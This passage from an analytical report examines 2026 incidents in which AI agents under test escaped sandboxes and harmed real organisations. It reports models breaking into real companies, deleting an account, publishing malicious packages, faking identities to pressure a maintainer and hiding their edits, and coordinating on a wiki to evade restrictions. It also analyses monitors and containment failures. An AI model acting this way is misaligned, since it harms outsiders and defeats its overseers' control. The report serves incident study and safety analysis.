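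The model used the quit command within four turns in every replay that began when it found its target gone. In replays that began later, while it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. An exit therefore seems to work best if the model knows about it before starting on an alternative.

This is the most direct evidence so far that an honest way to stop can prevent an agent with tools from acting out of scope. In the earlier arithmetic, stopping had to earn a reward to beat an exploit, but here a promise of no penalty was enough. The model may have treated failure as a loss or read the original instructions as an order to keep going, and the replays don't distinguish between these explanations. They also began after the task had become impossible, so they can't show how often the model would use the option to stop to avoid difficult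 work that it could finish.

The Opus 4.6 case shows what can happen when a model tries to stop a task and can't. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off. The model tried to abort the task because it could no longer finish, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. Over the rest of the run it tried to give up seven more times while also looking for other ways to reach the target, and eventually it found an outside machine and broke into it.

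Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the other three, largely because of the model's attempts to end the run. That seems fair on persistence, since the model would have ended the run if it could. But the broken command explains only why the run continued, and the model could have continued without attacking anyone. Its reasoning never addressed whether it had permission, and only three passages raised the possibility that a machine might have nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic has not replayed this transcript, so nobody knows how often the same model would have waited harmlessly for its budget to run out.

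A working exit would probably have helped less with the other two models. Opus 4.7 still had a target it could attack, and Mythos 5 had a plan it expected to succeed. Neither had concluded that its task was impossible, which was the condition for using the command.

### What changed Opus 4.7's behaviour

Opus 4.7 did not think it was in a simulation. When Anthropic paused its transcript and asked whether the company it was attacking was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time. It said 75 percent of the time that it had authorisation, arguing that the company had the right name and could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not extend that far.

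The replays started from the moment Opus 4.7 found the company. They distinguished reading, such as opening public pages or user data, from attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan the system.

| Added to the transcript | Read only | Changed, bypassed or scanned | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
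| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, which makes sense because the model already thought it was. A notice forbidding access cut the more aggressive actions by 90 percent, and a note from the operator ended all contact. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays in each row. If so, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

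Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, but only 1.5 percent of replays included an unprompted question about who owned the system or whether the model was allowed to attack it. This supports a change that Anthropic has since made to its rules for outside testers, who must now list what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the internet is unavailable. If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim would be false and the model would have to work out what the unexpected connection means.

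### What it took to stop Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was much harder to deter. Anthropic replayed its run from action 67, where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added technical signs that the systems were genuine. The model then said the systems might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. In one replay it noted that it seemed to have found the real package site, or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

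Mythos 5 stopped publishing the package by its original route only when Anthropic added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22 percent of these replays, it still looked for a simulated site where it could publish the package. Anthropic finds it concerning that an explicit statement was needed.

The model was also much more likely to stop if it had read a rule recently. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the message came immediately before its next move, 55 percent when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40 percent after three turns.

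Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The operator's note that reduced Opus 4.7's attacks to zero might therefore have been less effective in a longer replay. The effect also means the premise that nothing counts against an exploit can be false at one moment and nearly true a few turns later, even if the rules and the model stay the same.

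### Other models at the same moments

Anthropic also put newer models into the recorded runs just before a harmful step and let each take one turn. The table shows the approximate shares of replays in which the model did not go ahead with the step.

| Model taking the turn | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the incident | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
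| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | just under 50% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 was fairly consistent, but Opus 5 ranged from always holding back to almost never doing so. A developer who had tried Opus 5 only on the Mythos 5 transcript would have thought the problem was solved. Newer models did not always do better, since the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85 percent of the time in the research model's run. At the point where the research model had recognised a real company, even Mythos 5.1 stopped in only about 14 percent of replays, and Opus 5 never stopped.

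A model in this test inherits a long history of another model's decisions and gets one turn to react, which is not how it would face the situation in practice. Anthropic's simulations from scratch, described earlier, also found less harmful behaviour in its newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

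### How lucky was the stop?

A 5.5 percent chance of stopping within ten actions adds up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions carries the same independent chance, the probability that the model stops at some point in 200 actions is $1-0.945^{20}$, or 68 percent. On this assumption, the research model would probably have stopped fairly soon anyway, and luck mainly affected the timing.

The chances of stopping in each stretch of ten actions may instead be fully correlated. A model that has explained away a real company's name once may do so every time, for the same reasons. Then 5.5 percent of runs stop within the first ten actions and the rest never stop, however long they last. In a case between these two, half of all runs might have an 11 percent chance of stopping in every stretch while the other half have none. That also gives 5.5 percent over the first ten actions.

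| Assumption | Stops within 10 actions | Within 100 | Within 200 | Within 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 5.5% | 43% | 68% | 94% |
| Half the runs can stop, half cannot | 5.5% | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| Fully correlated chances | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Anthropic says it does not know whether the independent or the correlated case is more likely. Its other results give some reason to doubt full independence. The momentum effect suggests that a model's next decision depends heavily on its last few. The 5.5 percent also comes from a stretch that began with a real company's name visible. Without that clue the model never stopped, and later stretches might not contain one. But a model that explores a real company's systems is likely to keep finding signs that the company is real, and each is another chance to stop.

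The result is also sensitive to the starting figure. If the true chance per stretch were 3 percent, the estimate for 200 actions, assuming independence, would fall from 68 to 46 percent.

Even under the favourable assumption, a model could do a lot of damage before stopping. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 95 actions to get from finding the real company to deleting a user's account. A model with independent 5.5 percent chances of stopping would have stopped within 100 actions only 43 percent of the time. If the research model had moved at Opus 4.7's speed, it would more likely than not have done something comparable before it stopped. The research model did stop in response to evidence of harm, but the timing owed a good deal to luck.

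### Few cases, short replays and an inside investigation

The seven runs are a small sample, and they are not all independent. Four of them are from Opus 4.7, which confused the same fictional company with the same real one each time. Dividing by the total of 141,006 runs does not give a useful rate, because that total counts runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in most of them the model may never have found that access or had any reason to look for it.

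The rate can be far higher when internet access is certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test of Mythos 5, in which AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure applies to one model on one challenge, but the four incidents are hard to treat as one-in-twenty-thousand accidents in light of it.

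Replays can supply missing rates, but only for short stretches of a run. Anthropic's replays lasted from one to about ten turns, while the original runs took 10 to 34 hours and some had around 2,000 actions. A replay also starts with a transcript in which the model has often already misbehaved, so it can measure how readily the model continues, but not how often a fresh run would reach that point. The measured rates also depend on what the grader counts. From the same action in the Mythos 5 transcript, the model went ahead in about 77 percent of the single-turn replays, but acted outside its sandbox in only about 45 percent of the five-turn ones. As Anthropic advises, comparisons between versions of one experiment are more trustworthy than either number alone.

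The models' statements about themselves are even weaker evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it then claimed to be completely certain that nothing was real, and in 7 percent it stopped or limited its actions.

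Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools detected a signal that the setting was real in 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation. Their output can include made-up content, and Anthropic regards the result as only a weak hint that the model had unexpressed doubts. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest.

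Anthropic investigated its own models, chose where the replays would start and designed the graders. Its first account was more flattering than its later one. To its credit, Anthropic withdrew much of the first account, admitted a mistake in training Mythos 5 and published that model's transcript, but outsiders still cannot rerun most of the analysis. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

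Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems that its own staff have. This partly meets METR's requests, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists as the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. The article adds that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

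By early December 2026, METR had not published findings on the four incidents, and every replay figure for them so far comes from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released in October, does not cover the incidents. It was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

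## What limited the harm: barriers, outsiders, restraint and chance

Only one of the four Claude incidents ended because the model decided to stop. The other three ended in ways that nobody had planned as protection for outsiders. The remaining known incidents ended for various reasons, including a security alarm, a sceptical volunteer and some that nobody has identified.

### The remaining cases

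In its July 2026 test of Mythos 5, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The test therefore involved no failure of isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

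In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

Faulty instructions led agents in some runs to believe the task had no solution within its scope. But in other runs agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also did not tell the agents how they could use the internet, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions.

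Irregular, which built the exercises in the Claude incidents, was also testing other developers' models. On July 29 it told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's. OpenAI (2026) adds that the model found and used credentials for the site, and that Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's data.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a software vulnerability in another company's systems. The model also changed that company's internal systems, according to an unnamed source cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

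In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during another of Irregular's exercises. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly took no information.

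Another case involved no break-in. OpenAI agents doing timed research tasks could read the web but were not supposed to write to it. In May they found that they could edit DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. TechSpot reports 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names between May 11 and July 2. The agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

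OpenAI has also described an internal research model, trained to work for long periods, that got out of its sandbox to publish its work. The model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It opened a *pull request*, a public proposal to change a project's code, and later record-setting entries built on it. OpenAI learned of this only afterwards. It withdrew the model from internal use, added monitoring that can pause a session, and then brought the model back.

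An agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training, without being instructed to, and set off security alarms. The researchers reported this in their own paper, which is quoted in PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026).

All these cases come from tests, training or internal research. In early August, AISI wrote that there was no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere. Days later, an Australian's AI assistant carried out what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, after its owner asked it to book a sold-out fitness class.

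### The incidents compared

| Incident | Boundary that failed | Who noticed, and when | What ended it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Package server that sandboxes could reach | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | Many runs stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face shut out the rest | Intrusion into 41 servers; theft of private code, data and credentials |
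| Four Claude incidents, from January 2026 | Network left open by mistake | Anthropic, reviewing old records in July and August | Spent budget, unresponsive target, model's decision, timeout | Access to private data, one deleted account, malicious software on 15 systems |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Network left open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | Not reported | Break-in at one website |
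| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Network left open by mistake | Irregular told the developers in late July | Not reported | Changes to one company's internal systems |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Network left open by mistake | Irregular told the developers in late July | The model stopped | Access to three companies' systems |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | None, since internet access was deliberate | AISI's security team, on the fourth day | AISI, within about an hour | None found, beyond limited effects |
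| DseWiki, May to July 2026 | Ban on writing to the web | The wiki's administrator at the time; outside researchers in late August | Not reported | Thousands of unwanted pages |
| OpenAI model's pull request | Sandbox | OpenAI, afterwards | The model had published its work | None known |
| Alibaba-affiliated agent | Training sandbox | Security alarms, during training | Not reported | Unauthorised use of computing power |

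The AISI and Alibaba cases were the only ones in which an alarm at the organisation running the model caught the main episode as it happened. Anthropic learned of its first cases months later, and the companies Claude had broken into had not noticed before then either, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reported.

The list is therefore probably incomplete. Within hours of the DseWiki report, volunteers were finding more sites where such agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Developers also don't always publish what they know. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before outsiders exposed it. OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set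 misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### What kept the harm small

Designed barriers helped limit the harm. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm. At Hugging Face, access controls blocked one GPT-5.6 Sol agent's attempts to read more widely. OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's first attempt to reach the internet, though the agent then found a way round them.

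AISI detected the agent's activity partly by chance. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. After the agent had been active for about three days, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using that network to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. Without those restrictions, the agent might have had no reason to use the network, which was the only activity the monitoring picked up.

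Outsiders' defences limited the harm in several cases. Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents, and the maintainer in AISI's case refused the code. A member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. People had set up these defences to stop attackers, so they were not pure luck, but the organisations running the tests had not arranged them and could not choose whom their agents would approach. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

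Other outsiders were less careful or less fortunate. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour. McKerchar (2026) explains in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that one of the 15 systems that installed it was a security company's scanner. The scanner's job was to install and examine new packages, which gave the model a way in.

The models' own restraint is harder to assess, because one or two cases in which a model stopped are weak evidence that it would do so reliably. Google's model reportedly stopped when it recognised real companies, but by then it had broken in, and nobody has published replays that would show how often it would stop. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it did so within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

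The models' limited ability prevented some harm. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol put attack code on a server that it had made reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work. Mythos 5 used invented identities but failed to persuade the maintainer.

The agents' narrow aims probably limited the harm at Hugging Face more than any lack of ability did. They had administrator-level access and at least one key that could delete machines, but they were mostly looking for information about a test. Nobody had designed that limit as a safeguard. With the same access, agents whose task called for deleting or selling data could have done far more damage.

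Some outcomes depended on chance. On July 9 an OpenAI agent replaced a trusted test image (a ready-made copy of a test machine's software) on the package server with its own version. Any test machine that then started from that image would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that one did, and it mentions no barrier that would have prevented this. If there was none, the code was contained by luck. OpenAI also did not realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until their separate attack on OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm. Without that alarm, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

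### Layers that fail together

Security engineers usually stack several barriers, an approach called *defence in depth*. Suppose a model can harm outsiders only if three barriers all fail, and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million. Now suppose that some shared cause also disables all three at once in one run out of 1,000. If $s$ is the chance of the shared cause, $p$ is each barrier's own failure rate and $n$ is the number of barriers, the chance that they all fail is

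$$P = s + (1-s)\,p^n.$$

This comes to just over one in 1,000, about a thousand times the rate for independent barriers. The first two rows of the table show these cases, and the other two show what a designer could do about the shared cause.

| Arrangement | All barriers fail in about |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 run in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers with a shared cause of failure | 1 run in 1,000 |
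| Four barriers with the same shared cause | 1 run in 1,000 |
| Three barriers, one of them immune to the shared cause | 1 run in 91,000 |

Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, while protecting one barrier from the shared cause reduces it about 90-fold. Shared failures also tend to occur in batches, because a misconfigured environment exposes every run in it until someone notices the problem.

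Irregular's test environment was a shared cause of this kind. In The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular calls Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and it told Sabin that the same problems caused Google's. The four developers had separate models and safety teams, but one contractor's mistake affected them all. A source also told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Without full agreement, each side can wrongly assume that the other has put a barrier in place.

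OpenAI's package server was another shared cause of failure. Agents in many sandboxes could reach it, often with the same password, and they used it both to get online and to communicate with each other, which the sandboxes were meant to prevent.

Some barriers depended on the same assumption, that the models had no internet access. Anthropic told the models this when the network was in fact open, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as simulated. The same mistake therefore removed the technical barrier and weakened the models' restraint, which should have been the next barrier. The filters that block attacks were already off, so little protection remained. Anthropic now admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

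Even agents from different companies can affect each other. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

Persistence also weakens the calculation for independent barriers, because a barrier that rarely fails on a single attempt can still fail often over a whole run. Suppose each attempt to pass a barrier has an independent 1 percent chance of success, and an agent can make 100 attempts at each of three barriers in turn. It has a 63 percent chance of passing a given barrier and about a 25 percent chance of passing all three. If a monitor ends the run after five failed attempts at any barrier, the chance of passing all three falls to about one in 8,500. The barriers are equally strong in both cases, so monitoring that can end a run matters a great deal against an agent that keeps trying.

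AISI has also found that current models can get out of sandboxes that contain common configuration mistakes.

### Limited ability as the main protection

METR reached a similar conclusion about catastrophic harm. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, it agreed that the risk of such harm from misaligned Claude models had been low as of July. Its main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

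The review concerned catastrophe, but the incidents show that models can already cause smaller harms. Models' limited ability gives less protection against both kinds of harm as they improve, even if nobody removes a barrier. Suppose an agent's fake identities persuade one maintainer in 100. Over ten independent attempts, it has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a better model persuades one in five equally careful maintainers, that chance rises to 89 percent.

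### Ordinary carelessness, rare accident or predictable result

The main disagreement is about what will happen as models become more capable. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, thinks that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. In the Claude incidents the models used weak passwords, exposed pages and reused credentials, and controls that stop a human attacker would have stopped them too. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many other security experts agree basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If they are right, the number of incidents should depend mainly on how carelessly people set up tests, and laboratories that get basic security right should see few incidents even with much more capable models.

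This explanation fits Irregular's cases very well. It is less convincing for Hugging Face, where agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the package server and got back online about two days after responders had repaired it. Ordinary security practice would still have helped, since many sandboxes shared a password, which is a basic mistake. But "basic controls" has to include limiting the damage from flaws that nobody yet knows about, which is hard. McKerchar, who sells security products, also says the models' own training could "provide defence in depth".

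In its August report, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of conditions. On this view, severe incidents should stay rare as models improve, provided that developers prevent those conditions from occurring together.

Later disclosures make that harder to maintain for misbehaviour in general. In September, OpenAI reported six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up company earnings it could not retrieve. In two others, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. None was nearly as severe as the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could still be right that the most severe cases are rare. But by then its explanation had broadened. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were "a combination" of inadequate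 controls and models that had improved faster than expected.

Some critics argue that the way developers train and test models systematically produces such incidents. A test of hacking ability needs a capable model with its filters off, a realistic target and a secret answer. Developers also train models to keep trying, and each new model can find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. If these conditions are unavoidable, incidents should become more frequent or more serious as models become more capable, and each fix should work only until a model finds another way out.

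Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they favour persistence and creativity and run many thousands of times, and that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. But these conditions are less fixed than they would have to be for the argument to hold. A hacking test doesn't need a route to the internet, and a tester can check that a task has a solution. Mythos 5.1's clean record in Anthropic's sandbox simulations also shows that a more capable model doesn't have to test its barriers more often.

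Others argue that models must behave well even when barriers fail, because a model that keeps trying has to get past containment only once. Anthropic makes the related point that containment does not address why a model acts harmfully. On this view, a model's disposition should matter more as its ability grows, and two models behind the same barriers could have very different safety records.

AISI's test offers some support. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, with the internet open to both. The comparison is imperfect because the runs were not independent, as later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind. AISI recommends containment that does not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits. A well-behaved model still adds a layer of protection, but a developer can't safely count on it without knowing how reliable it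 is, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic's methods can't yet establish this.

### What the laboratories have changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run inside separate virtual machines, behind two independent network barriers. It is building tools that can halt every run of a given kind, and others that would end a test if on-call staff do not respond to an alarm. It also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems.

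Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then introduced a monitor that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of its recent internal tests found other sandboxing mistakes that models had used, but none had led to harm outside the sandbox. Before outside evaluators test an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, they should now confirm that each challenge has a solution and have the model try to escape under close supervision.

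Some of Anthropic's changes came before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10 percent of the environments. Some flawed environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's staff similarly let a run continue after the alert on June 27. A better monitor therefore helps only if people act on what it finds or if it can stop the run itself.

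AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring, and now requires testers to justify internet access for each test. OpenAI will now disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve outside organisations can take longer, and most of the serious incidents so far would probably have been in that group.

These measures add layers of protection, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence of how independent the layers are of one another. Much of the new monitoring relies on AI models to review other models' actions. If a monitor and an agent have had similar training, they may make the same mistakes, such as mistaking a real company for part of a simulation. The monitor would then be worst at catching the attacks the agent was most likely to carry out.

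## What research on near misses says about harmless failures

People might worry less about the next AI incident because none of the known ones was a catastrophe. Researchers have studied this reasoning in people who deal with spacecraft, hurricanes and nuclear weapons. They call an event a *near miss* if it could well have ended in disaster and chance helped to prevent that. An AI incident that stayed harmless through containment luck is a near miss in this sense.

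### How people judge a near miss

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. They judged the manager by the outcome, even though it was partly due to luck.

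A second set of studies looked at how near misses affect people's later decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley had participants plan a rover's daily operations in a computer game, where they could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A team may therefore become less cautious after a near miss even if it has correct statistics.

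Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that near-miss information made people less likely to buy flood insurance, including people with a special interest in risk.

However, the effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared two ways of seeing near misses in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and led to more precautions.

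If a random pattern of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the near miss *resilient* under the first interpretation and *vulnerable* under the second. The run that Anthropic's research model ended by itself was also open to both interpretations, until replays showed how rarely the model stopped.

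Better wording has a limited effect on how many precautions people take. Sandman (2014), a specialist in risk communication, notes that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss, one described in alarming terms, take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss at all. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people took fewer precautions after a harmless near miss than after no information or a near miss with visible bad consequences. So the alarming description mostly removes false reassurance.

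### When an escape should reassure

Feeling safer after a near miss can be rational. Sandman gives the example of a storage tank that has almost exploded hundreds of times. If nobody knows what share of such events end in an explosion, each harmless one is evidence that the share is low, which justifies some reassurance. But if safety staff already know that a small share end in an explosion, more near misses mean more danger.

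Harmless failures are more reassuring the more of them there have been. An *escape* here is an incident in which a model gets past its containment. Suppose someone thinks the share of escapes that become catastrophes is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 100. One harmless escape should lower their probability of the higher rate from 50 to 48 percent, and ten in a row should lower it to 28 percent. Strong relief after one or two harmless escapes is therefore far out of proportion to the evidence.

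The opposite error is to treat every small failure as a sign of coming disaster. After a disaster, investigators nearly always find earlier near misses that look like obvious warnings. Sandman asks whether the tank that exploded had more near misses than the tanks that didn't explode. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the near misses predicted anything.

### What zero catastrophes rule out

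A run of harmless escapes does put a limit on the danger. Suppose that each escape has the same independent chance $p$ of becoming a catastrophe. The chance that $n$ escapes all stay harmless is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 26 percent, ten escapes in a row would stay harmless only 5 percent of the time, so ten harmless escapes rule out anything higher at 95 percent confidence. In general, the highest rate they leave open is

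$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is large.

| Escapes, none catastrophic | Highest rate per escape still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The true rate could be far lower than these upper limits. But if it is at the limit after $n$ harmless escapes, the next $n$ have a 95 percent chance of including at least one catastrophe, whatever $n$ is. So 100 harmless escapes don't rule out a 95 percent chance of catastrophe in the next 100. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless escapes, and no sensible developer would want to collect that many.

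The calculation also assumes that the escapes are independent, but several known escapes involved the same model or the same mistake by a contractor. If ten escapes amount to only three independent trials, the limit rises from 26 to 63 percent.

Each new generation of more capable models weakens the inference further, because a weak model that escapes its sandbox but fails to do damage provides little evidence about a model capable enough to succeed. If only the last ten of 100 escapes involved models as capable as today's, the limit for today's models is 26 percent, not 3 percent.

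Unnoticed incidents can make the limit too low or too high. Suppose that, besides ten known harmless escapes, there was an eleventh that did catastrophic damage, but nobody traced the damage to an AI model. The limit should then be 36 percent. Counting unnoticed harmless escapes would lower the limit per escape, but it would also raise the number of escapes. If there were 40 in a year instead of ten, the limit per escape would fall to 7 percent, but the expected number of catastrophes in another such year could still be as high as 2.9, compared with 2.6 for ten escapes.

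Organisations overlook near misses, perhaps most often when their safety is poor. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its *safety climate*, roughly how much priority staff think the organisation gives safety, was low. Reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety over other goals. A laboratory that lists few incidents may therefore be careful, or it may not be looking for them.

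### Accidents that nobody foresees

A low rate in the past would help less if the worst accidents arise in new ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In a *complex* system, small failures in separate parts can combine in ways the designers never considered. If the system is also *tightly coupled*, one failure causes others before the staff have time to understand what is happening. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, because most of its failures can wait until the next day.

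Perrow argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2011, the year of the Fukushima disaster, that better regulation, design and training can always prevent some serious accidents. But he also argued that a few systems are too dangerous to exist because no effort can make them safe.

One difficulty with this theory is that a defender can explain away any good safety record by saying that the accident has not happened yet. In a 1993 book, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory against the record of American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident. If good management explained that record, the archives should contain few serious close calls, but formerly classified files revealed a series of them.

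In the abstract *Limits of safety*, Sagan says that adding backup safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden ways for them to fail together. AI barriers that share a weakness can fail together in the same way. He adds that tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and that members' own interests restrict what the organisation learns from accidents and near-accidents.

In 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Drollette, one bomb came down by parachute and caught in a tree, while the other ended up under almost 20 feet of mud. In 1963 Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, told officials in a secret meeting that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. A table of accidents and their consequences would list this crash as causing no nuclear explosion, just like a crash in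 which every safety device had worked.

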